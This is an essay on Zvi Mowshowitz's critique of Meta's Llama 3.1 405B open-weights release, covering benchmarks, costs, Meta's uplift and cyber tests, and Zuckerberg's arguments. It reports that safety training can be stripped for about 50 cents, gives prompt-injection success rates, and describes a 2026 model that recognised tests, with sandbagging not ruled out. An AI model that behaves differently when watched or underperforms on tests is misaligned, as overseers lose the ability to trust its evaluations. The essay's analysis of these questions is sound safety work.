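# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Llama Llama-3-405B?" and Meta's Case for Open Weights

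## The July 2024 release and Mowshowitz's verdict on it

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that anyone could download. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an accompanying letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", arguing that the whole field should develop this way. Zvi Mowshowitz responded to both the model and the letter within days in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*. He writes a widely read newsletter that covers new AI models, papers and policy arguments at great length. He thinks future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, but he is also an enthusiastic daily user of current ones.

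### The terms of the dispute

A language model is, for practical purposes, its weights (also called parameters), which are billions of numbers set during training that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, which makes it an open-weights model. A hospital can copy them to its own servers, run the model on patient records without sending the records elsewhere, and modify the model as it likes. Zuckerberg calls this open source. Mowshowitz prefers "open weights" because Meta keeps much of what goes into its models private.

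OpenAI's GPT-4o is a closed model. Customers use it through ChatGPT or a paid interface (an API), while the weights stay on servers that OpenAI controls. OpenAI can therefore change the model overnight, retire it, or cut off a customer who uses it to write scam emails.

Most of a model's training consists of predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given "How do I boil an egg?", it may add three more cooking questions, as a web page might, instead of answering. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on thousands of questions with good answers turns a base model into an assistant, and a law firm could fine-tune that assistant again on its own contracts. Distillation means training one model on the output of another. For example, a company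 might have a large model write out solutions to a hundred thousand maths problems, then use them to train a model small enough to run on a laptop.

### What Meta released

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes Meta's dense model with 405 billion parameters, all of which are used to process every token (a word or a piece of one). Meta chose this design over a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters at a time, because dense models are more stable to train. The model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, with knowledge up to the end of 2023, while its predecessor, Llama 2, was trained on 1.8 trillion. About half of the new training text was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta released both the base model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, along with models of 70 and 8 billion parameters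 that it had improved using the larger one. Mowshowitz found size, a lot of good data and competent execution behind the model, but no secret ingredient.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, which matches the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). The figure mattered in July 2024 because California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B used 38% of that, so the bill would not have covered it. Mowshowitz saw no sign that Meta had changed anything to stay below the threshold, and he presumed that the largest Llama 4 would exceed it.

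Zuckerberg argues that open AI models will become the industry standard, as the free operating system Linux did, and that this is the best outcome for developers, Meta and the world. He wants to keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. Shibu (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'*, attributes this aim largely to Zuckerberg's experience of building Meta's services on a platform that Apple controls.

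### The verdict

Mowshowitz thought the 405B was probably the best open-weights model of its size at release. He placed it near the best models in existence, but behind GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in practice. He called this judgment preliminary because he had received far less user feedback than after other big releases.

Mowshowitz expected people to use the 405B model mainly to make other models, by distilling it, generating training data with it or using it to evaluate them. Anyone who just wanted a chatbot had little reason to choose it. He thought its use in making other models would be the release's largest direct effect, and he disliked this because a strong, freely available model helps whoever is behind, which in his view included America's rivals.

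Mowshowitz was "99%+" confident that the model was safe enough. He based this on what people already knew about GPT-4-level models, not on Meta's own safety tests. He expected some spam and phishing, but doubted that spammers would use a model this expensive to run when a smaller one would do. Leaving national security aside, he thought the release was good for the world.

The precedent worried him more. Meta cannot take back weights once it has published them, and Zuckerberg had named no level of capability at which Meta would stop publishing them. Mowshowitz writes that he would have called the release good on balance if Zuckerberg had accepted that there was such a limit, even at a higher level of capability. "Instead, I am dismayed," he writes. Most of his objection is to the policy, so someone could accept his assessment of this model and still reject his view of later ones.

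### How good the model was

Zuckerberg presented the model as competitive with closed ones, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it on par with the best of them. Mowshowitz let this pass as corporate hype that was closer to true than it used to be. Meta's researchers were more careful, and wrote that the model was on par with GPT-4 and close to matching the state of the art. These are some of the scores, in per cent, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*:

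| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 | 46.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in many subjects) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 66.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 | 80.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 | 68.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 96.8 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 95.1 |
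| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 88.5 | 80.5 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
| Nexus (using software tools) | 58.7 | 56.1 | 45.7 | 56.7 |

The 405B beats GPT-4o on nine of the sixteen tests in Meta's full list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has scores on fifteen of them, and the 405B beats it on eight and ties it on one. Counting wins is a poor guide because several come on tests such as GSM8K, where every strong model scores above 95% and less than a point separates them. On GPQA, the hardest of the question-and-answer tests, Claude leads by more than eight points. Willison looked at the same numbers on release and thought, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, that the model did belong in the class of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both his view and Mowshowitz's "not yet fully true" are fair readings of the table.

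Mowshowitz complained about the rivals Meta chose. The table has no Gemini model, although it has a category for long documents, which were Gemini's speciality. Google's small open model, Gemma, is in the table but has no scores in that category. Mowshowitz was also right to find the tool-use results bizarre. On BFCL, the old GPT-3.5 Turbo beats GPT-4o with a score of 85.9, and Claude comes top on one tool-use test but is far behind on the other.

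His most pointed complaint was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet belonged in the same class as Llama's 70B model, because it seemed to cost about as much to run. The 70B model scores almost thirteen points lower than Sonnet on GPQA, so if he was right, Meta had needed a far larger model to come close to Anthropic's medium-sized one. But Anthropic had not published Sonnet's size, so Mowshowitz was guessing from speed and price. He says "I presume" at one point in the post but elsewhere states the guess as fact.

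Meta also had people compare answers from pairs of models. By Mowshowitz's reading, they clearly preferred GPT-4o to the 405B, but in English they preferred the 405B to Claude, both on single questions and in longer conversations. The Claude result does not fit well with his ranking. He replied that such results depend on whom one asks, and worried that people may at some point become unable to tell which of two models is smarter and start judging them on other things. He kept Claude as his main model. He had only a few user reports, from people who chose to answer him. One found the 405B surprisingly weak, with only a small gain over the 70B. Another compared it to Linux on the desktop, saying it had many of the features but few people were likely to choose it for work. Others were warmer about the base model, which they found unusually coherent.

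A larger set of human judgments was still to come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Mowshowitz quoted two prediction markets, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as a probability. One gave the 405B a 29% chance of ranking first, and the other gave it a 74% chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model then in fifth place. Together the prices implied a chance of about 45% that the model would beat GPT-4 Turbo without reaching the top. Mowshowitz remarked that this was a lot to put on the narrow window between ratings of 1257 and 1287. Under the rating formula, a model 30 points ahead of another should win only 1/(1 + 10^(−30/400)) of their contests, or 54%.

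MSPoweruser's *Meta's Llama 3.1 scores impressive head-to-head comparison to GPT-4o* reported the model in joint third place with a version of Gemini, behind GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in second. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below it. The event forecast at 29% therefore did not happen at the model's debut, while the one forecast at 74% did, and Mowshowitz was right that Meta's own results made first place unlikely. Metaculus' *Will a Llama model be ranked #1 overall* (2024), a separate forecasting question about the end of September, resolved "No" after its forecasters had given it an 18% chance.

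Still, no open model had ranked so high before, and the 405B tied GPT-4o on questions in English. In late May, the best open model was Llama 3 70B, with an Elo of 1203, 84 points behind GPT-4o, according to the prediction market *What will the highest elo of an open-source model on chatbot arena* (2024).

The 405B does better on a later index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, than it did in Mowshowitz's assessment. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the model a score of 128, the same as GPT-4o and two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's best model from three months earlier scores 121. At release the 405B ranked second of the 67 models Epoch tracked; it has since fallen to 169th of 248, and the best score is now 173. By this measure Mowshowitz was right about Claude but too harsh in placing the 405B behind GPT-4o, at least for what benchmarks capture. The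 gap to Claude also varies by test. It is two points on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Claude solves 18% and the 405B 8%, and on WeirdML, which asks for working code on unusual machine-learning problems, the scores are 31% and 21%. Gaps like these last two would be more noticeable when working with the models than when reading exam scores.

### What it cost, and who would want it

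Zuckerberg claimed in his letter that developers could run the 405B on their own machines at roughly 50% of the cost of GPT-4o. Alyssa Vance, whose response Mowshowitz reprints, laughed out loud at this. She said the figure held only for a company with millions of dollars of dedicated hardware, a full-time engineering team, a piece of Meta software that hardly anyone knew about, and enough demand to keep dozens of users on the model around the clock. The company also could not be one of the largest technology companies, because Meta's licence excludes them.

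The hardware part of the objection is easy to check. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 810 gigabytes. Meta also prepared a version at one byte per parameter, which needs 405 gigabytes. Willison noted that this version fits on a single server, but it still needs far more memory than a home computer has. When Mowshowitz asked the 70B model how to set up the 405B model, the answer wrongly gave 16 gigabytes of graphics memory as enough.

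But Vance was talking about self-hosting, which few customers had to do. Open weights allow any cloud company to rent out the model, and some soon charged $3 per million tokens for both input and output, when OpenAI charged $5 for input and $15 for output on GPT-4o. At those prices, the 405B cost less than half as much as GPT-4o for any job with fewer than nine input tokens per output token. But it ran more slowly than GPT-4o, and other hosts charged up to $35 per million output tokens. For simple work, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had launched days earlier, was cheaper than all of them at 15 cents for input and 60 cents for output. The letter's 50% figure was therefore attainable, but more easily by renting the model than by self-hosting, as Zuckerberg had described.

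Mowshowitz concluded that there was "not that broad a window" in which the 405B was the right choice, but he listed exceptions. Some users need to keep their data private or refuse to depend on a supplier. Others want the base model, want to learn, or want adult content that the closed services forbid. Together, these exceptions cover more demand than his phrase suggests, and the first two might be ordinary requirements for a hospital or a bank.

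The exception Mowshowitz took most seriously was training other models, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output for this. Meta had just changed its licence to let developers improve other models with Llama's output, though according to Willison, researchers had mostly been ignoring the earlier restriction. Mowshowitz also made an exception for people who "want to do something actually bad". The first concrete project he came across was a proposal to fine-tune the 405B into a new Sydney, the early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that had become notorious for threatening users.

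## Whether Meta's safety tests could have found a danger

Anyone who can turn the 405B into a new Sydney can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Meta had given the released assistant safety training, fine-tuning it to refuse such requests. It also reported that Llama 3 gave would-be attackers no significant uplift, meaning that they did not do significantly better at harmful tasks with the model than with ordinary tools such as web search. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was safe but thought Meta's tests had not shown it.

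### What a test of open weights has to cover

Mowshowitz argues that a developer must "test the thing you are irreversibly causing to exist in the future". Meta cannot recall published weights, so its release includes whatever people later make from them. Removing safety training is cheap. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the cost for Llama 3 70B at 50 cents. An attacker will therefore use a version that does not refuse, and a test of uplift has to give its subjects that version. Developers can make one, known as a helpful-only model, by leaving out the safety training. Ideally, Mowshowitz adds, testers would also fine-tune the model to make it stronger and connect it to software tools, since attackers can do both.

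A model might be able to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure but refuse almost every request about it. Test subjects using that model would do no better than subjects with a search engine, and the researchers would truthfully report no uplift. That result is useful if the model is closed, since the refusals stay in place and the developer can watch for people trying to get around them. But it is of little use in judging an open model, because the first person to remove the refusals gets the full benefit of the model's capabilities.

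Any large developer could easily meet Mowshowitz's minimum standard, which is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. He lists fine-tuning and tools only as the ideal. Taken literally, that ideal is impossible to meet, because nobody can test every version that strangers will make over the next five years, or tools that do not exist yet. A workable rule might be that testers put in about as much effort as a serious attacker would.

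### Developers who want safeguards

A bank that uses Llama for its customer-service chat wants the model to behave well and avoid bad publicity, so it has no wish to remove the safeguards. Mowshowitz treats safety for this kind of customer as a separate question, on which he thought open and closed models were equal.

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, published on the day of the release, Meta's security researchers (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) made nearly the same distinction, separating risks to third parties from risks to an application's developers and users. Their results on the second kind mostly support Mowshowitz. Prompt injections (instructions that try to override the developer's) succeeded against the 405B 22% of the time, a rate comparable to GPT-4's. The model suggested insecure code in 30.6% of code completions, compared with 29.8% for GPT-4 Turbo.

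Mowshowitz quotes Meta's main Llama 3 paper as finding that the 405B went along with malicious requests to run code 10.4% of the time. Confusingly, Wan and colleagues give 1% in their discussion of the same risk. Mowshowitz also complains that he can't make sense of the main paper's general safety scores, and decides to judge by experience instead.

Llama Guard, one of the filters Meta released with the model, checks what goes into the model and what comes out. According to Wan and colleagues, it cut the 405B's compliance with requests for help in cyberattacks by about half, but wrongly blocked 10% of borderline but acceptable requests. A bank may find the protection worth those errors. An attacker running the model at home will leave the filter off, so it doesn't protect the third parties Mowshowitz was worried about. Wan and colleagues also recommend the filter against phishing and hacking,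 but their advice is for companies that host the model and want to prevent misuse.

### What Meta tested in 2024

Five of Meta's tests bear on harm to third parties. They compare with Mowshowitz's standard as follows:

| Test | Version of Llama 3 | Fine-tuning for the task | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated phishing | Helpful-only | None | None |
| Hacking study with 62 people | "Unmoderated", without a definition | None | None; subjects copied text to and from a chat window |
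| Hacking without human help | "Unmoderated", without a definition | None | Could run commands, with a simple set-up |
| Exploiting flaws in small programs | Instruction-tuned; no mention of a helpful-only version | None | None |
| Planning a chemical or biological attack | Not stated | None reported | Web search, a library of papers, code execution |

Wan and colleagues write that they used helpful-only versions in the phishing test so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Mowshowitz reasoned the same way, but his suspicion that Meta had tested only the refusing model was wrong about phishing. The two tests with an "unmoderated" model are harder to judge, because the word could mean that the model had no safety training or only that no separate filter, such as Llama Guard, was used. The second reading fits the heading over the results, which refers to risk "without guardrail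 mitigations", since "guardrails" elsewhere in the paper are separate filters. Still, the subjects' complaints that the researchers reprint are about poor suggestions and long-winded answers, and none is about refusals. For the test on small programs, the researchers seem to have used the ordinary fine-tuned assistant, so Mowshowitz's criticism may well apply there.

### The hacking study

For the study with human subjects, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in breaking into computer systems, and half were technical people without that experience. Each spent an hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking a different one using both a search engine and the 405B. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed: scanning the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and taking full control.

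The novices completed 32 phases in total without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. On phases that they reached in both hours, they were about nine minutes faster on average with the model. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with it. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant. The p-value for the novices was 0.34, so if the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. No novice took full control of a machine in either hour.

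A study this small could easily miss a real effect. If researchers measure 31 people twice and use the usual 5% threshold for significance, they have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of (1.96 + 0.84)/√31, or 2.8/5.57, which is about half a standard deviation of the individual changes. If that standard deviation were one phase, the novices would have needed about 16 more phases in total, 48 instead of 32, for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. They would usually have missed a true improvement of a quarter. This calculation is only a guide to the scale, because the researchers used a different test that also took account of time, but they too say that the study could detect only large effects.

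Everyone used the model in the second hour, which makes the results harder to interpret. Subjects may have carried over tricks from the first hour, which would make the model look more useful than it was. They may also have been short of time by then, and at least one avoided interrupting the model's long answers because observers were watching. Both would make the model look less useful. The researchers varied which machine came first, so a difference in difficulty between the machines should not matter much, but they had no group that did both hours without the model. They concluded that they could not tell whether the novices' improvement came from the model, chance or bias in the design.

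Mowshowitz didn't raise any of this, since he was asking which version of the model the subjects had. For the hacking study, the statistical problem looks more serious than the question of which version was used. Even if the model had never refused a request, testing 31 novices on two easy machines could not have ruled out a moderate benefit.

### Phishing and hacking without people

In the phishing test, a language model with an invented job and interests stood in for a human target. The model under test tried to persuade it to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment, and a judge model decided whether the attempt had succeeded. Meta's main paper reported that the 70B model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the 405B model in 14%.

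Mowshowitz found it strange that the 70B model did better than the larger 405B, and wondered whether the 70B had been the judge. Wan and colleagues say only that a single model did the automated grading. They ran 250 cases per model, so if the percentages refer to those cases, the 70B succeeded about 60 times and the 405B about 35. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide between two equally good models. Either the 405B was less persuasive, or the judge's scores reflected something other than persuasiveness.

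Four people also rated ten conversations from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90 and the 405B 2.62. Across the models, their scores agreed well with the judge's, which is some reassurance about the grading. But the ratings don't show whether a real employee would react as the simulated one did, a limitation Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

In another test, the model worked alone, issuing commands on one computer to try to break into another. It had a list of leaked passwords, one of which worked. The 405B made 23 attempts, each up to 100 steps long. It was good at scanning the network but mostly got stuck after that. None of the four models compared completed any of the challenges that the researchers had classed as high-risk.

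Mowshowitz's point about tools is strongest here. The researchers had simply told the model to act as an expert attacker, without using any of the usual techniques for making a model plan or check its work. They wrote that a skilled attacker who fine-tuned it or built better software around it might get further. Wan and colleagues also gave models a plain prompt to exploit flaws in very small programs written for the test. The 405B did best of the models tested and beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than a fifth, which they judged to be progress but not a breakthrough. Google's Naptime project, which the researchers cite, gave models proper tools for finding software flaws and got results up to 20 times better on an earlier version of Meta's own benchmark. If better software can change a score that much, a low score from a model without it is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve with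 the same weights.

### The chemical and biological study

Meta published the least about the most dangerous subject, chemical and biological attacks. In the main Llama 3 paper, it describes giving teams of two people six hours to plan a fictitious attack of this kind. Some teams could use only the web, while others could also use Llama 3. Experts scored the plans, and Meta reported no significant uplift from the model.

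The model in this study could search the web, consult scientific papers and run code, so in that respect the study came closer to Mowshowitz's ideal than the hacking study did. But section 5.4.5, which describes the study, does not give the number of teams or the size of the difference between the groups. Readers therefore cannot repeat the calculation above and must trust that the study was large enough.

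The researchers also don't say whether the Llama in this study would refuse requests. That matters more here than in the hacking study, where an ordinary security trainee might have asked many of the questions. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, so if Meta used the standard assistant, its result may show mainly that the refusals worked. Mowshowitz's criticism stands for this study until Meta says which version it used.

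### Meta's reply, and whether there was anything to find

Joshua Saxe, who co-wrote *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, publicly answered Ladish's concerns in an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints. Saxe said that he respected the concerns and that Meta had shown its work by publishing a paper on its security assessment, releasing the tests and providing new filters. This is a fair answer to a charge of secrecy, because outsiders could rerun the automated tests on a modified 405B, which they could not do with the weights of GPT-4o. But they could do this only after the release, too late for a bad result to help Meta decide whether to publish the model.

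Wan and colleagues also argued from the phishing results that Llama was unlikely to be more dangerous to third parties than models already available to the public. The comparison is relevant, since a criminal with GPT-4 gains little from a slightly worse model. Ladish objected that OpenAI can shut down a malicious customer's fine-tuned GPT-4o, while Meta cannot do the same with Llama. He thought the 405B might be the first open model that attackers would prefer to a closed one.

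This also weakens Mowshowitz's own grounds for confidence. Much of the experience he relied on was with GPT-4, which refuses some requests and which OpenAI can monitor. By the standard he applied to Meta, that experience is weaker evidence about a version of the 405B without safety training than his "99%+" implies.

Later evidence supports him, though. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Those models were about a year newer than the 405B, so it is unlikely that the 405B would have clearly helped novices with laboratory work.

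The trial could have missed a moderate effect too. If the researchers split their subjects evenly, the rule of thumb puts the smallest effect they could reliably detect at 2.8 × √(2/76.5), or about 0.45 standard deviations. On a task that half the novices could complete without AI, that is about 23 percentage points. Hong and colleagues also studied beginners, so their result is weak evidence about trained scientists, and it does not cover chemistry or cyberattacks. The result makes Mowshowitz's belief about 2024 more plausible, but does not quite justify his degree of certainty.

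### Meta's tests in 2026

Mowshowitz had also predicted that if Meta kept publishing the weights of ever stronger models, one of them would eventually be dangerous, and that tests like those of 2024 would very likely fail to reveal the danger. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a stricter framework for catastrophic risks, which the company applied to its new model, Muse Spark.

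Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, rates Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk as "high" without refusals, filters and other safeguards. The rating means that Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help, for example, a small group of moderately skilled people make a weapon. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. With the safeguards in place, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model in its own app.

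These tests meet much of Mowshowitz's standard. Meta used a helpful-only version of the model to estimate the upper limit of what it could do, and adjusted the tools and surrounding software to avoid underestimating it on tasks it does on its own. The tests also flagged a possible danger, which counts against his prediction that Meta's testing would miss one, at least for this model.

Meta left out malicious fine-tuning, however, explaining in a single sentence that it assumed users would not have the weights. That assumption is sensible for a closed model, but it means that the final rating of "moderate or lower" does not apply to an open release. The rating relied on refusals, the detection of persistent misuse and the long-term monitoring of suspicious users. Someone with a private copy can remove the refusals and is not subject to the detection or monitoring, so the rating to start from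 for open weights is "high".

That would not settle whether publishing the weights adds much danger, because other open models already existed. In Meta's comparison, one unnamed open-weights model scored 56.3 on practical tasks related to biological threats, ahead of Muse Spark's 50.0. Muse Spark scored higher on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3. Meta ran these comparisons on the ordinary Muse Spark, so refusals may have lowered its scores.

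A model may also recognise when it is being tested, and could then behave better than usual or hide what it can do. This problem hardly figured in the argument over Llama, but it affected the 2026 tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. Meta found that this awareness had some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of the three about dangerous capabilities. It did not find sufficient evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming, but admitted that tests of behaviour alone could not rule out a sufficiently sophisticated deception.

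By July, Meta could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity before safeguards were applied either, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The company again relied on safeguards to lower the rating.

In October, Meta published weights after all. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that open weights raise considerations of their own and that Meta added safety training for that reason. It also says the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework and showed strong safeguards. But it mentions no test of modified weights, even though fine-tuning can undo safety training and Meta points developers to software for tuning the model further. The announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". In April, Meta had promised a new report if it released the model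 in a substantially different way. It had also put off a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new biological weapons until a later release called for one. To meet Mowshowitz's standard, the new report would have to include results from a version that testers had deliberately fine-tuned for harm, not just high refusal rates on the model as published.

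## The letter's arguments for open weights, premise by premise

Meta's tests could show at most that one model was safe to publish. In his letter, Zuckerberg makes the much broader argument that open weights should become the standard for AI, including the most capable future models. Mowshowitz found the arguments so familiar that he told readers they could safely skip both the letter and his response. But some of his objections are much stronger than others, and he misread the letter in several places.

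Mowshowitz does not want to ban open models, and has "zero problem" with the release of the 70B model. He thinks the dispute is over "some upper bound" on the capability of open models "at a given time", and over whether ordinary safety rules should apply to them. Zuckerberg instead compares open weights with a world of only closed models, which Mowshowitz calls a "fever dream". Showing that open models do good therefore doesn't answer Mowshowitz, because the letter's arguments would have to hold for the most capable model that anyone can build. His position is incomplete, since he doesn't say where the limit should be or who would set it. The phrase "at a given time" suggests that the limit could rise, perhaps once companies had fixed the software flaws that a new model could find.

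### AI as the next Linux

Zuckerberg recalls that big technology companies once each built their own closed version of the operating system Unix. Linux, whose code anyone could change, was at first just cheaper and easier to adapt. Over time it became more advanced and more secure than its closed rivals, and it now runs most cloud servers and phones. He expects AI to develop the same way.

Mowshowitz objects that Linux became safe because its users wanted the same kind of safety as everyone else. A hospital that runs Linux patches a security flaw because the flaw endangers the hospital. If it patches late, it suffers most of the damage itself and can fix the problem afterwards. A fraudster who has removed Llama's refusals does not want to restore them, and the victims are other people. Mowshowitz also complains that a reader of the letter would hardly know it was about AI.

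Mowshowitz overstates the contrast. Criminals use Linux too, and a company that neglects its servers may let attackers use them against others. But he was talking about future, more capable AI, where the harm to outsiders could be far greater and impossible to undo. One commenter on the post offered a better defence, arguing that Zuckerberg meant the comparison to be about control. On this reading, ChatGPT is closed like the iPhone, and Zuckerberg wants Llama to be open like Android or Linux. The commenter added that if weights are too inscrutable to count as open in that sense, Llama could at least be open like Windows, which lets developers build what they like on top of it.

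On that reading, the comparison works fairly well for price, adaptability and the tools that other companies build around a model, but less well for how the model itself improves. A programmer who fixes a line of Linux can send the fix to the maintainers, who can include it in the next version. People who fine-tune Llama mostly produce separate models, and the next Llama depends on Meta paying to train it. The history of Linux also doesn't show that publishing a model capable of serious harm would be safe.

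### Scrutiny and unintended harm

Zuckerberg divides AI harms into intentional ones, where a bad actor uses a model to hurt people, and unintentional ones, where a model causes harm that the people running it didn't intend. His everyday example of unintentional harm is bad health advice. He argues that open models should be much safer in this respect because they are more transparent and more people can examine them, as with open-source software.

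Mowshowitz wrongly writes that the letter does not mention existential or catastrophic risk, "even to deny" that it is a concern. Zuckerberg mentions the worry that models might copy themselves or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment, and he counts most of the "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios" as unintentional harm. The phrase shows that he did not take them very seriously, but he still offers an argument. Most catastrophes would be unintentional, and scrutiny makes unintentional harm less likely, so openness makes most catastrophes less likely. Mowshowitz could fairly have complained that Zuckerberg spends only a few sentences on it.

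His main objection still applies to that argument. He accepts the division between intentional and unintentional harm but says that Zuckerberg treats every unintentional harm as somebody's mistake. Harm can also come from everyone following their own incentives. For example, a hundred trading firms might use AI agents, and each might find that it makes more money if no human has to approve the trades. None of them has made a mistake from its own point of view, and more scrutiny of the model would not slow them down, because the agents are doing what the firms want. Mowshowitz fears that people will more generally hand more and more authority to AI because their competitors do. He argues that with open weights, nobody could limit this without monitoring every computer.

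Companies that sell closed models compete too, so keeping models closed does not remove the problem. But it does mean that a government has only a handful of companies to regulate, instead of everyone who has a copy. His objection therefore shows that openness makes a collective remedy harder, but not that closed companies would agree on one.

Zuckerberg's premise about scrutiny is partly right, and Mowshowitz grants that scrutiny is an advantage overall. Researchers with the weights can study what happens inside a model and repeat one another's experiments, which a paid interface rarely allows. But they can't read 405 billion numbers the way a programmer reads code. One commenter doubted that many research groups had the resources to make good use of such a large model, and suspected that the teams at Google and Anthropic would learn the most from it. Scrutiny alone also didn't make Linux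 secure, since people had to want the flaws fixed.

### Large actors checking small ones

On intentional harm, Zuckerberg distinguishes individuals and small groups from states. He accepts that individuals may one day use AI to create entirely new harms, and says that the balance of power will then be critical. He argues that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and large institutions can keep bad actors in check because they have more computing power to run them. His example is Meta's use of AI systems to find and stop attackers on its social networks.

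Mowshowitz mistakenly places this distinction under unintentional harm, but this doesn't affect his argument because his objections are all about deliberate attackers. He says Meta can protect its networks because its tools are better than the attackers', and publishing the best models gives that advantage away. The letter's wording supports him, because Zuckerberg argues for equal models using an example in which the models are unequal. He credits Meta's "more robust" systems with stopping less sophisticated actors, who often use smaller AI systems.

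Mowshowitz also asks why anyone should expect compute to be decisive. Software security offers a possible answer. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each search with a given model has a 1% chance of finding any particular flaw. A company that runs 1,000 searches and repairs whatever it finds will leave, on average, about 0.004 flaws (100 × 0.99^1000). If it runs only 100 searches, about 37 flaws remain, and an attacker who runs ten searches with the same model should find three or four of them. The numbers are invented, and real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, but the example shows how the side with more compute could win with the same model, as long as it searches first.

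Publication gives both sides the model on the same day, so the defender loses that head start unless someone arranges it beforehand. A small charity with an old website may never run its 1,000 searches. The argument also depends on having something to repair. Mowshowitz points out that many threats have no defender in the position Meta has on its own networks. A government with a thousand times the compute of a terrorist group might develop a vaccine sooner, but it would still have to test, make and distribute it while people were falling ill. Zuckerberg's argument is plausible for software that somebody maintains, but he gave no reason to believe it for biological weapons.

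### Theft by China

Zuckerberg then turns to states, especially China. He writes that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive is "relatively easy", and that most technology companies are far from making it harder. If American companies closed their models, he argues, a few big companies and America's adversaries would end up with the leading models, while startups and universities would go without. He adds that America's advantage is decentralised and open innovation, so closing its models would make the country less likely to lead at all.

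Mowshowitz reads Zuckerberg as saying that nobody can ever keep a model secret from China. Zuckerberg's claim that theft is "relatively easy" is milder and describes security in 2024. Mowshowitz exaggerates only a little, though, because Zuckerberg also writes that closing models "will not work", and Mowshowitz was responding to Zuckerberg's interview with the newsletter writer Rowan Cheung as well as to the letter. The milder claim is also less useful to Zuckerberg, since if theft is easy because companies are careless, they could take more care. Mowshowitz calls the labs' security "woefully inadequate" and wants them to lock down their models.

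He quotes two people who thought this could be done. Arthur Breitman, a software entrepreneur, pointed out that China had failed to steal or copy several key military technologies, such as the design of nuclear submarine propellers. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, thought that weights were easier to protect than code or ideas because a thief has to move hundreds of gigabytes. Sending out the 405B's 810 gigabytes would take 18 hours at 100 megabits per second, but 75 days if the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. Such a limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, so companies would also have to control who could reach the servers.

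Heim thought releasing the 405B was beneficial, but he rejected the idea that theft and publication have the same effect. A state that steals a model keeps it hidden to exploit it in secret, while publication also gives the model to criminals and every other government. This is a strong point against Zuckerberg, but it also undercuts a remark by Mowshowitz. He found it "curious" that in Zuckerberg's account the thieves would keep the stolen models from America's friends, which is what thieves would do if Heim is right.

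Mowshowitz also argues that, however good security can get, someone who believed every model would leak should want to stop dangerous models from being built, since it would be too late afterwards. Zuckerberg draws the opposite conclusion without explaining why the result would be safe.

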